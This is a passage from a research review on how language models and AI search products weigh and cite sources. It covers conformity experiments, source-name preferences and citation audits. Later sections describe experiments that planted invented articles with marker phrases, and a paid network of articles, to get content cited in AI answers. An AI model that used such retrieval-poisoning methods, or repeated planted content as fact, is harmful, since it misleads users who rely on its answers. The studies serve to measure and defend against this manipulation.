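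In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) showed four models a yes-or-no question along with an answer that every member of a group had supposedly given. The group had one, three, five or nine members, labeled as friends, experts or other language models, and its answer was wrong half the time. When nine respondents gave a wrong answer to a question about a short passage, the models followed it 36.5% of the time if the respondents were labeled experts and 16% if they were labeled language models. Friends had about the same influence as language models.

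Following nine experts can be reasonable, and the prompt gave no sign that these were right only half the time. If nine independent engineers blamed a pump, a reader would have good reason to believe them. The better criticism is that the model could read the passage and check the answer itself. Also, its only evidence that the experts existed or had reached their answers separately was the sentence that described them.

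Models in such experiments may be reacting partly to the presence of an answer in the prompt, regardless of its source. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), an unattributed wrong answer changed the model's answer 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% when the wrong answer came from one named speaker. A test that compares a sourced claim with no claim therefore risks measuring the effect of the answer rather than the source. Comparing labels, such as experts and friends, avoids this problem because the answer appears in both prompts.

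### Telling a model how reliable a source is

None of the labels above includes a source's track record. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) asked small reasoning models four-choice questions, added a sentence suggesting one of the answers, and stated how often the source was right.

Bayes' rule gives the correct response exactly. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, its suggestion has this likelihood ratio:

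likelihood ratio = 3r / (1 − r)

When the source's stated accuracy is 25%, the rate of pure guessing, the ratio is 1 and the suggestion should change nothing. At 95%, the ratio is 57. At 5%, it is about 0.16, so the suggestion should make the suggested answer less likely. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore multiply the ratio by 361. On average, it multiplied the suggestion's effect by about 4.3 in Qwen 3.5-2B and 1.5 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt stated that the source was always wrong.

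The models gave similar credit to sources with no expertise. A professor's suggestion had the most influence, but a friend's and a dog's had nearly the same effect. The dog's suggestion multiplied the odds of Qwen and Gemma choosing its answer by seven or more. Even a suggestion from a "malicious actor" trying to mislead the model raised the odds by a little over half. Telling the models outright that an answer was not correct made them less likely to choose it, but they did not treat a poor record as a reason for doubt.

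Guo and colleagues tested the accuracy figures only on these two models, and larger models may do better. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives some reason to think models can use a record with care. It gave six models an informant's record of accuracy in predicting observable events such as river levels. Five extended their trust to the informant's claims about other natural causes but not to claims about spirits. This resembles the rule that an account's record of identifying weapon fragments should not support its accusations of fraud. However, natural and spiritual causes are much further apart than weapon identifications and fraud accusations.

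A stated percentage is also easier to use than a real record, which a model would first have to compile from an account's old posts. None of these experiments required a model to do that.

### Whether reasoning helps

A model that reasons before answering can notice that a source is unreliable without changing its answer. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure. One source disagreed with the rest and, in some versions, supported its estimate with statistics that could not be right. In one example, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, with a margin of error about fifty times too narrow for the sample.

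When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed claims with impossible statistics in isolation, it found the flaw every time. In the group chat, its estimate moved about two thirds of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure, whether the statistics were valid or impossible. GPT-5.4 gave the analyst's figure slightly less weight when the statistics were impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin "suspicious" in its reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight, estimating 52% to 55% when the other sources had said about 82%.

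The models gave almost no extra weight to a source that used technical jargon from the wrong field. They gave more weight to a source that described a plausible method, but rarely checked its numbers against that method. A pseudonymous investigator who explains a sound method deserves the extra weight, but a hoaxer who copies the style of such an explanation may receive it too.

More reasoning may not reduce source bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gave models from four families up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of thinking and found no reliable reduction in six cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an initial number. It did not test deference to sources, so the result is only indirect evidence about source bias.

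Source labels seem to matter less when the text contains everything a model needs to judge it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to assess comments containing logical fallacies, which can be judged from the text alone. Labels credited the comments to humans, AI or both. The labels affected people's judgments, while those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable. In the depot story, the volunteer's camera angles are closer to this kind of evidence than the dock worker's report of an engine overhead, which a model can only accept or reject based on how much it trusts the source.

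## Testing which sources an agent selects when it searches

An agent, meaning a model that runs its own searches, chooses among results that differ in both source and content. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compares the pages that agents cite with all the pages their searches return. The cited pages generally come from higher-ranked websites, and the paper presents this as evidence that agents prefer authoritative sources. But the website ranking, Tranco, measures popularity, and popular sites may also have better pages, so the same pattern could appear even if the agents ignored source names altogether.

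Researchers can separate an agent's preference for a source from its preference for the content in two ways. They can keep the text fixed and change only the name attached to it, as Schuster and colleagues did, or they can take real search results and compare equally good items that appear in the same position. Changing the name shows more clearly whether the source caused the choice. Comparing real results is closer to what users get, but it depends on how well researchers can measure whether items are equally good.

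### The same text under different names

Khan and colleagues tested whether a source's name affects a model's choices. They attached outlet names to equivalent news stories, journal names to paraphrased abstracts and shop names to identical products, then asked the model to choose the better item in each pair. A source's score is the share of comparisons it wins, so every source would score about 50% if names made no difference.

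Some of the preferences varied sensibly with the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the paper was about health and 19% when it was about computer vision. A model choosing by prestige alone would have picked the journal for both subjects. Best Buy, an American electronics chain, won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. The adjustment was imperfect. For papers about language processing, a physics and mathematics journal called *Symmetry* ranked above a specialist workshop on machine translation. The subject also mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most cover everything.

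Other preferences were erratic. When Khan and colleagues replaced the names of news outlets with their follower counts, some models preferred larger followings and others preferred smaller ones. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour fewer followers when asked directly, but more followers when choosing between stories. Schuster and colleagues found a more consistent preference for large followings, perhaps because the accounts they tested differed more clearly than two large news outlets do. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age in years and to its founding date, although both give the same information. Models were consistent only about the h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers, and always preferred the higher number.

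The strength of the preferences also varied between models. The win rates of news outlets had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, but 4 in a DeepSeek model built on the same base and trained further in a different way. A developer's choices late in training can therefore greatly change how much source names affect a model's selections.

Khan and colleagues tested whether names still matter when the articles differ, using AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three real articles. It chose with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, and with an added instruction to disregard any preconceptions about them. In three more versions, the researchers swapped the names between articles of different leanings.

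Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often than left-leaning or centrist ones, and showing the outlets' names widened the gap. But models still selected a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Someone who audited only the final choices would have mistaken part of this outlet preference for a political one. Telling the models to disregard preconceptions sometimes widened the gap further.

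How often an outlet appears in the training data doesn't seem to explain its ranking. Khan and colleagues searched ten public collections of training text for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", which the news prompts had used. Fox News appeared in many such documents and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. This is a rough check because the models' own training data is not public.

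### Handles and impostors

A model can only apply a source's reputation if it recognises the source. GPT-4.1-Nano's strong preference for Associated Press Fact Check nearly disappeared when the label was the organisation's X handle, @apfactcheck, or the address of its X page. It then scored about the same as an average outlet, as if the model no longer recognised it. Using the organisation's own web address as the label caused no such drop. Many models ranked outlets similarly under their different names, so this weakness varies between models.

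The opposite mistake would help impostors, such as the account that posed as a Reno television station after Charlie Kirk was shot. Khan and colleagues did not test fake handles. Images may carry the same risk. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models that read both images and text associate different news brands with different levels of credibility, and warns that people could exploit this to launder or suppress content.

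A test of impersonation should first establish whether the model knows the real web address, because otherwise the model can't compare the fake with it. *ClaimMirage* (2026), which studies how claims inside web addresses affect models' judgments of online threats, checks this by separately asking five models to name the official domains of 64 brands.

### Matching items in a live search

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 agents search the live web. The agents handled 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for places to stay and 2,536 for research papers. An agent wrote a query, received up to ten results and could select any number of them. It saw each result's title, text snippet and web address, but could not open the page.

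To find equally good items, Song and colleagues had another language model check every result against every requirement in the request, such as "machine washable" or a price limit. They did not give this model web addresses or source names. Its answers matched those of human checkers on 85% to 89% of the requirements, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Two results from different sites formed a matched pair if they met exactly the same requirements.

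An agent could still select a matched item because it came first in the list. The researchers therefore showed each list many times, moving the items by one place each time until each had been in every position. For example, if Amazon and Walmart both offered headphones that met the same requirements, the researchers could compare whether the agent selected each retailer's pair when that pair was third in the list.

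Counting wins would not be enough, because a site could win often just by facing unpopular rivals. Song and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which rates competitors from their results against one another and gives more credit for beating a strong opponent, much as chess ratings do. Their version allows for ties, in which the agent selects both items or neither. If an average site has strength 1 and another site has strength s, the chances that this site wins, loses or ties are in the proportions s : 1 : ν√s, where ν reflects how common ties are. The preference score is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing:

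preference score = (s − 1) / (s + 1 + ν√s)

With s = 2 and ν = 2, for instance, the site wins 34% of the time, loses 17% and ties the rest, which gives a score of +17 percentage points.

All 12 agents preferred some sites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. Every agent favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Sites that host posts by the public scored poorly, as the range of scores across the 12 agents shows.

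| Site | Products | Places to stay | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | −13 to −37 | −24 to −51 | −21 to −38 |
| YouTube | −12 to −35 | −8 to −46 | −10 to −34 |
| Facebook | −13 to −37 | −19 to −52 | not among the 20 most frequent sites |
| Medium | not among the 20 most frequent sites | not among the 20 most frequent sites | −5 to −26 |

However, agents did not avoid every site where anyone can publish. GitHub Pages, a free host for project and personal websites, scored between +8 and +17 in searches for research papers.

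### When the better item loses

Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met all the requirements that the other met, plus one more. Among cases where the agent selected just one of the two, they measured how often it selected the worse item. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a dispreferred source, the median rate across agents and types of search was 68%. The rate was 2% when the sources were swapped and 19% when both were neutral.

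The direction of this result is expected, because a source counted as "preferred" if its items tended to win matched comparisons in the same searches. The size is more informative, because the preference was often strong enough to outweigh a whole requirement. The 68% may be somewhat too high because the judge made some mistakes. Some of the "better" items were probably no better, and in those cases the preferred source would have won anyway.

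A bad reputation also mattered more than a good one. In product searches, GPT-5.6-Luna chose a worse item from a neutral source over a better item from a dispreferred source 78% of the time. It chose a worse item from a preferred source over a better item from a neutral source only 30% of the time. Most agents showed the same imbalance in all three types of search, though it was usually smaller.

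### Hiding and swapping the names

A matched pair can still differ in ways the requirements don't capture. For example, a Facebook post may mention the right hotel without being a useful place to book it. Song and colleagues therefore replayed the searches of 11 agents with web addresses hidden and source names replaced by "the website".

Hiding the names weakened the preferences. Restoring the names raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of dispreferred sources by 5.9 points. In nine of the 11 agents, more than 80% of this effect came from the address alone. These shifts were smaller than the median scores among the most frequent sites, which were +15 for preferred sources and −18 for dispreferred ones. Much of the preference in live search therefore probably came from the content, or from clues in the text that still revealed the source.

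Next, the researchers took matched pairs of items, one from a preferred source and one from a dispreferred source, and swapped their addresses. The agent had to choose exactly one item from each pair. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often five of the 12 agents selected the same item when it carried the preferred source's address.

| Agent | Products | Places to stay | Research papers |
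|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 (only 15 pairs) | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

GPT-5.6-Luna selected an item 63.5% of the time under the preferred address and 36.5% under the other, a difference of 27 points. The difference was positive for all 12 agents in all three types of search, although in a few cases it was small enough to be chance. The address was the only sign of the source, and it led only to the site's home page, so it gave no information about the item itself.

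### Fair inference or error

The swap shows that the name affects the agent's choice, but not that the agent is wrong to use it. A source's reputation is evidence about what the agent can't see. In one example, a user wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and neither snippet gave a price. The agent selected the one from Walmart because of "typical Walmart pricing". That is a reasonable guess. Adding the missing price weakened the preference, as one would expect if the agents were using reputation in place of missing information.

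The preferences also had some basis in quality. Among the 20 sites each agent saw most often, those whose items met more requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.78 for products, 0.60 for places to stay and 0.68 for papers. An agent is therefore often right to expect more from a site with a high average. But once it can read that two items meet the same requirements, the site's average should affect only its judgment of what it still doesn't know about them.

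An invented example shows how unreliable an unfamiliar shop would have to be to justify choosing a worse item from a trusted one. A user wants a machine-washable shirt. The trusted shop doesn't state whether its shirt is machine washable, but 60% of similar shirts are. The unfamiliar shop states that its shirt is. If the trusted shop delivers what it describes 98% of the time, its shirt has about a 59% chance of being what the user wants (0.98 × 0.6). The agent should choose that shirt only if the unfamiliar shop delivers what it describes less than 59% of the time. Some sellers are that unreliable, but an agent needs evidence about the seller before it assumes so.

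Some errors can be identified without knowing how reliable any source is. For example, opposite reactions to a large following can't both be right, and neither can different reactions to the same age. The prompt in the AllSides study described a good article as well written, informative and unbiased, qualities a reader can largely judge from the text. A source's name may still be a clue to whether editors checked the facts, but it doesn't affect how well the article is written.

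Most of the other preferences cannot be judged fair or unfair from either study. Khan and colleagues describe the preferences without judging whether they are desirable, and Song and colleagues measured whether items met requirements, not whether their claims were true. For news, judging fairness would require a record of which reports turned out to be right.

### What this implies for pseudonymous investigators

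Neither study tested pseudonymous investigators, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Song and colleagues treated each website as a single source, so a careful weapons analyst on Reddit would get the same score as everyone else there. If the low scores also apply to news, an agent could choose a newspaper article over the volunteer's analysis of the depot fire even when the article answers fewer of the user's questions. The scores may not apply, because a Reddit thread can be a good place to publish an analysis of a video even though it is a poor substitute for a hotel listing.

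A few sites run by individuals turned up in the searches for papers, and the agents' preferences for them differed. Llama-4-Scout favoured the engineer Eugene Yan's personal site by 21 points, two GPT models avoided it by 30 and 37 points, and the other nine agents showed no clear preference.

Many investigators have names that a model has never encountered. The closest evidence about unfamiliar names comes from a study of product rankings. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5, rank five product pages for each of 24 questions from the Italian market. They changed only the names on one page. The page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand and product name than under invented ones. A less popular real brand, paired with an invented product name, still ranked 0.19 places higher than an invented brand. When the page carried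 the name of a real brand other than its own, a more popular brand had no clear advantage over a less popular one.

A name apparently helped if the model recognized it, even if it wasn't famous. A new pseudonym might therefore start at a small disadvantage that fades once enough people write about its owner. Rewriting the page in a clearer or more authoritative style, without changing the facts, moved it up only 0.02 places. If the same is true of investigators as of brands, better prose will not make up for an unknown name.

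Giving the model a record of an investigator's past accuracy might help more. Khan and colleagues also had models choose among Amazon sellers, most of them little known, using prices, delivery times, ratings and customer feedback. The models used this information but weighted it differently. Mistral-Nemo relied more on ratings and feedback, and Llama-3.1-8B relied more on price. An investigator's record could serve the same purpose as a seller's rating, but it doesn't come in a standard form as sellers' ratings do.

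The user's history can also change which sources an agent selects. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The models received the same ten search results for each question. Adding a one-sentence memory that the user liked a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect.

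Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited one. An answer may cite such an article to correct it rather than endorse it. Still, an agent that selects an outsider's report may do so because of what it remembers about the user rather than the outsider's track record.

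A direct test could borrow Hagar's fixed search results and clear the agent's memory. It would pair real reports by pseudonymous investigators that later evidence confirmed or refuted with what institutions said at the time, including cases where the institution was wrong. Each investigator's report would appear under a newspaper's name, the investigator's handle and an invented handle, in every position in the list. Comparing the real handle with the invented one would show whether the agent recognises the investigator.

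The researchers would also need to add and remove the investigator's track record separately from the evidence in the report, such as coordinates or matching photographs. The track record should count only for the kinds of claims it covers. The investigator's name should matter less when the agent can open the page and check the evidence itself.

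## Auditing what AI search products cite and how easily new posts enter

The experiments so far controlled what a model saw. Nobody outside the company can do that with a finished product such as ChatGPT, so researchers audit it instead. They ask it many questions, collect the links in its answers and count how many lead to each site. An audit describes what users get, because it covers the whole system from the index to the final answer. But the counts are hard to explain, because an outsider can't see which part of the system produced them.

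### How an audit works

Companies don't publish the questions people ask their AI search products, so auditors have to find or write their own. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, took questions from a website where people put a question to two AI search models and pick the better answer. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, combined health and politics questions from the same website with questions people had asked a climate chatbot. Liu and colleagues wrote 120 questions, split equally among products, technical documentation, news and personal experience. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, wrote 614 questions covering 21 industries.

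| Audit | Data from | What it tested | Questions | Runs per question | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | March to May 2025 | 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity | 24,069 conversations | one on each of two models | 366,087 |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | by May 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 712 | one | about 32,700 |
| Liu and colleagues | March 2026 | 10 Chinese and Western products | 120 | one | 17,211 |
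| Zhen and colleagues | June and July 2026 | Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen, each on the web and as an app | 614 | three | 160,860 |

Questions from real users are closer to ordinary use, although people who visit a website for comparing AI models probably ask more about technology than most people do. In a designed set, the researcher's choice of how many questions to include on each topic, such as shopping or law, affects every overall percentage.

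Repeated runs matter because the retrieved pages vary from run to run, as seen in the traces of ChatGPT's searches. A single run is enough to estimate what share of thousands of links goes to news sites, since the random differences largely cancel out, but it is a poor test of whether a product would cite one particular page.

The auditor then sorts the sites into types, which takes judgment. Allaham and Diakopoulos count PubMed Central, a library of journal articles, and PubMed, an index of abstracts, as government sites. The US National Institutes of Health runs both, and together they account for almost half of the government citations among the 25 most-cited sites. If they counted as scientific literature, the government share of citations to those 25 sites would fall from 33% to about 18%. Sohu, a Chinese portal, carries both reporters' articles and posts by registered users. Yang's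 data classifies it as a news outlet, while Liu and colleagues list it among the platforms where registered users can publish.

AI search products differ widely in the language of the sites they cite. Liu and colleagues put the same mixture of Chinese and English questions to every product. Of the sites that Baidu's Wenxin cited, 94% had Chinese titles, compared with 24% for ChatGPT. On average, two products shared only about seven of their 20 most-cited sites. Some Chinese products also strongly favoured their parent company's sites. Baidu's sites received 24% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share in other products, and ByteDance's sites received 26% of the citations from its product Doubao. This may be because a company has the most complete index of its own pages, but either way readers are shown more of that company's sites.

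How often a product cites official sources also depends on the topic. Zhen and colleagues found that government sites received 15% of citations for questions about law and between 1% and 4% in most consumer industries. An audit made up mainly of shopping questions will therefore find few official sources, even if the product cites them whenever they are relevant.

The date of an audit matters most for news. Zhen and colleagues found that the number of cited pages halved with every 39 days of page age for time-sensitive questions, and with every 68 days for questions where time mattered little. An audit of answers about the depot fire would therefore probably find different sources on the first morning than a month later.

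The same product can cite different pages in its app and on its website. When Zhen and colleagues combined all three runs, Qwen's app and website had no cited page in common for 64% of questions. DeepSeek's overlapped much more. Researchers therefore can't learn much about what Qwen's app users see by auditing its website.

### What the products cited

About 9% of the citations in Yang's data went to news outlets and about 10% to social media. The rest went to other sites, including those of technology companies and reference works. News citations were concentrated in a few outlets, especially in OpenAI's models, where 23% went to Reuters and 12% to the Associated Press. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67% of the news citations in OpenAI's models, 32% in Google's and 29% in Perplexity's.

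Yang also estimated each outlet's political leaning from whether Democrats or Republicans shared its articles on Twitter. Most citations went to centrist outlets. Between 15% and 26% went to left-leaning outlets, depending on the company, and at most 1.2% to right-leaning ones. This fits the experiments in which models preferred articles labelled with the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. But an audit can't show whether the model favoured those outlets or the search engine returned few right-leaning articles.

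News was even less visible in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos. Wikipedia was the most-cited site, with 3.6% of all citations, and The Guardian and the American broadcaster PBS were the only news organisations among the top 25. Government sites received 33.0% of the citations to those 25 sites, and the two social media sites, Reddit and YouTube, received 8.8%. The combined share of 41.8% is easy to misread because it groups sources with almost nothing in common and covers only the top 25 sites, which received 24% of all citations. The government and social media sites on the list received about 10% of all citations.

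Of the 7,675 sites that the four products cited, 59% appeared only once, so a ranking of the most-cited sites is a poor guide to the full range of pages that users see.

The Chinese-language products cited news sites more often. Zhen and colleagues found that news media received 29% of citations, specialised industry portals 24%, social media and independent creators 16%, companies' own sites 13% and government sites 4.5%. These figures are provisional. The researchers' institute shares its name with Aidso, the commercial monitoring tool that collected the data, so they may have an interest in the results. The questions, dates and definitions of news also differed, so the gap between 9% and 29% is not a reliable measure of how much more weight Chinese products give to news.

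### Unreliable and machine-written pages

Yang matched news outlets to quality ratings compiled from fact-checkers, researchers and rating organisations such as NewsGuard. Among rated outlets, low-quality ones received about 4% of citations from OpenAI's models, 8% from Google's and 10% from Perplexity's. This is reassuring, but 19% of the news citations went to unrated outlets, which tend to be the smaller or foreign ones for which a rating would be most useful. The ratings also don't cover the 91% of all citations that went to sources other than news outlets.

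More than half of the low-quality citations from Google's models went to one site, indiatimes.com, home of the Times of India. It was the news site those models cited most, and it fell below Yang's threshold for high quality. A slightly different threshold could therefore have changed Google's figure considerably.

Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for pages written by AI rather than rating credibility. Pangram, a detection program, flagged 16% of the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. In tests, Pangram flagged none of 200 texts written by people before 2022, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

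A machine-written page can be accurate, and a scientist who writes in a second language may use AI to improve a sound paper. The program flagged 44 articles on PubMed Central, about 4% of those it checked there. On some small sites about health and the environment, it flagged every page. One site with 28 flagged pages, Factually, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that accuracy is hard. When an AI search product cites a page like that, it uses another AI system's summary as evidence. The great majority of flagged pages came from outside the 25 most-cited sites, so an auditor who checked only those sites would have missed them.

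Zhen and colleagues report a "quality score" for each site, but it measures how well the site does in traditional search, using factors such as its age and how many of its pages Baidu has indexed. The study therefore has no finding on low credibility. Government sites scored lower on average than social media, so treating the score as a measure of credibility would be misleading.

Users may not notice poor sources. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited outlets had a detectable effect on the choice, but users tended to prefer longer answers. A company that adjusts its product to such votes gets little incentive from them to cite better sources.

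### Reddit in August 2026

Reddit's sudden decline in ChatGPT, which Klonick and DiResta described, shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* gives figures from Promptwatch, a firm that tracks brands' visibility in AI answers. Reddit averaged 3.83% of ChatGPT's citations from 18 July to 7 August. Its share had fallen below 1% by 14 August and then averaged 0.52%, a drop of 86%. Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell by 31% in Google's AI Mode and 11% in its AI Overviews.

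The cause of the drop is unconfirmed. Promptwatch says the obvious candidate is a change in how ChatGPT selects sources, but it can't rule out a fault in its own data collection and calls the size of the drop provisional. Readers should treat marketing firms' figures with similar caution, because the firms sell visibility data and outsiders usually can't check which questions they asked. Klonick and DiResta's account makes it less likely that the drop was entirely a measurement error.

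A simple identity shows what could have happened:

citation share = retrieval share × (the site's citation rate ÷ the average citation rate)

A site's retrieval share is the proportion of retrieved pages that come from it, and its citation rate is the proportion of its retrieved pages that the answer cites. Reddit's citation share fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. ChatGPT's searches may have returned a seventh as many Reddit pages, for example because the index changed, or they may have returned as many as before while the model cited far fewer of them. Counting links can't distinguish these cases, and only the second would be a change in how the model treats Reddit.

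Reddit's users did not suddenly become less accurate in either case. Promptwatch had also reported a steep drop in October 2025, from a share of 3.2% in September. If its figures are comparable, Reddit's share had fully recovered by July 2026. A site's reliability rarely changes that much or that fast, so a product's citations can't be tracking it closely.

The share for the whole site also doesn't show which of its users get cited. *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an audit in which Reddit AI search picked formal and highly upvoted comments more often, and comments in the language of personal experience less often. Popular comments may be better on average, so this isn't necessarily a bias, but it is worrying for breaking news. A search that favours votes and a formal tone could easily have missed the comment that helped to solve the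 Brown University shooting, which was one man's personal account of what he had seen.

### Test posts about things that did not exist

Counting links shows which sites a product cites, but not how hard it is for a stranger to get cited. Liu and colleagues found that six to ten of each product's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. But the cited pages on those sites may come from institutions, such as a public broadcaster with a YouTube channel.

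They then tested directly whether newly published articles could reach AI search answers. They invented a concept with no presence on the web and published articles about it, using made-up phrases and figures as markers. Any marker in a later answer would almost certainly have come from the articles. They did the same for an invented product and for an opinion on an already widely discussed subject. Every day for a week, they asked ten AI search products questions about each topic.

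| Topic | Products that cited a test article | Answers citing one, after the first citation | Answers containing a marker, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The table's percentages leave out products that never cited the articles and the days before a product first did, so they show only how often a product cited an article once it had started to. Over the whole week, across all three topics and all ten products, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a test article and 7.5% contained a marker. These overall figures show how often a user would have come across a test article.

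The invented concept is the easiest case for a new source, because no other pages compete with the test articles. A product that cites the only relevant pages on the web has searched well, but it errs when it presents a new, unreviewed article as established knowledge. Breaking news can create the same lack of competing pages, as it did for the Edward Crabtree hoax after the Bondi attack.

The invented product was as new as the concept, so novelty alone doesn't explain the results. But the questions about the product asked for recommendations, and real products could compete in the answers. Because the three topics differed in several ways, Liu and colleagues don't attribute the weaker effects to a single cause. They repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and entertainment. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one AI search product. Over the week, 32% of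 2,100 answers cited a test article and 29% contained a marker.

A citation also meant different things in different products. Once Perplexity had found the articles on the invented concept, it cited them in 37% of answers but never repeated a marker, while Doubao repeated a marker in 66% of answers. Counting only citations would have missed most of this difference.

For five further topics, Liu and colleagues published one article on a site that AI products often cited and a closely matched article on a site that the products rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers sooner. The most likely explanation is that it benefited from the site's standing, either because the ranking favoured the site or because search engines visited it more often. Five pairs aren't enough to distinguish between these two causes.

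Liu and colleagues deleted all the articles after 11 days and continued querying the products for four more days. Citations fell, but several products kept citing the deleted pages, probably from stored copies. This is harmless for an invented concept, but an accusation against someone like the student falsely accused at Brown could keep appearing in answers after its author had withdrawn it.

Liu and colleagues suggest some defences but didn't test any. A product could limit how much one site contributes to an answer, give less weight to very recent posts, and warn readers when an answer depends on such posts. Giving less weight to very recent posts would also affect eyewitness accounts, while a warning would leave them visible.

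### A network of paid articles

Companies now sell influence over AI answers, a service called generative engine optimisation. Some vendors do ordinary work on a client's own website, while others publish articles promoting the client through accounts that look independent. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to publicise an invented research method. An hour after the posts went up, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such posts get cited.

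In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a whole operation of this kind on three Chinese publishing platforms. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts published them, and looked for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They analysed 1,985 accounts with 466,357 apparently paid articles, though they inferred the payment for all but the two they had ordered. In a sample checked by hand, about 92% of the accounts that the method had assigned to the network belonged there.

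Tang and colleagues then put nine shopping questions to nine AI products, usually three times each, and counted matching cited pages at three levels of strictness. The strictest level counts only pages by the network's accounts, the middle level adds apparent copies on other sites, and the broadest adds any page that names the client, including genuine reviews. The table gives the share of cited pages at each level for all nine products together and for four of them.

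| Product | By a network account | Including apparent copies | Including any page naming the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine products | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The paid share lies between the first column, which misses accounts that the researchers didn't find, and the last, which includes honest coverage. The researchers confidently traced none of the pages ChatGPT cited to the network. Wenxin's figures are high partly because it favors Baidu's own sites, and 27% of its citations led to Baidu's self-publishing platform, where the network was active. All nine questions were ones that the network's articles were written to answer, so the shares in ordinary use are probably much lower.

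It is less clear whether the articles changed what the products recommended. Tang and colleagues asked 14 other questions and found that answers named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading competitor 68%. They don't know how often the clients would have appeared without the campaign. Clients with more articles were no more likely to appear in answers.

That last finding seems to contradict Zhen and colleagues, who found that repetition mattered a great deal, but the two studies counted different things. Tang and colleagues counted articles published, while Zhen and colleagues counted cited pages that mentioned a brand. A brand mentioned in only one of the pages an answer cited got into the answer 2% of the time, compared with 60% for a brand mentioned in 11 or more. Publishing hundreds of articles may have no effect if the search returns only two of them. If it returns many,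 the model's repetition bias can take effect, unless the product recognises that the articles come from one operation.

Official records gave some protection. A regulator had penalized one client, a stock-advice company, and the network had published articles defending the company. When Tang and colleagues asked whether the company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the penalty.

The network's accounts had little standing of their own. On the platform where Tang and colleagues had the most complete data, the median account had nine followers. They argue that articles got into the search results because of the platform's reputation, although no editor had reviewed them.

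Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of a platform's articles come from established writers who are right 95% of the time, and 20% come from new accounts that are right half the time. The platform's average is 86%. A product that judges every article by that average overrates the new accounts by 36 percentage points and underrates the established writers by 9. It also underrates good outsiders on platforms with a poor average.

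### What citation counts reveal about trust

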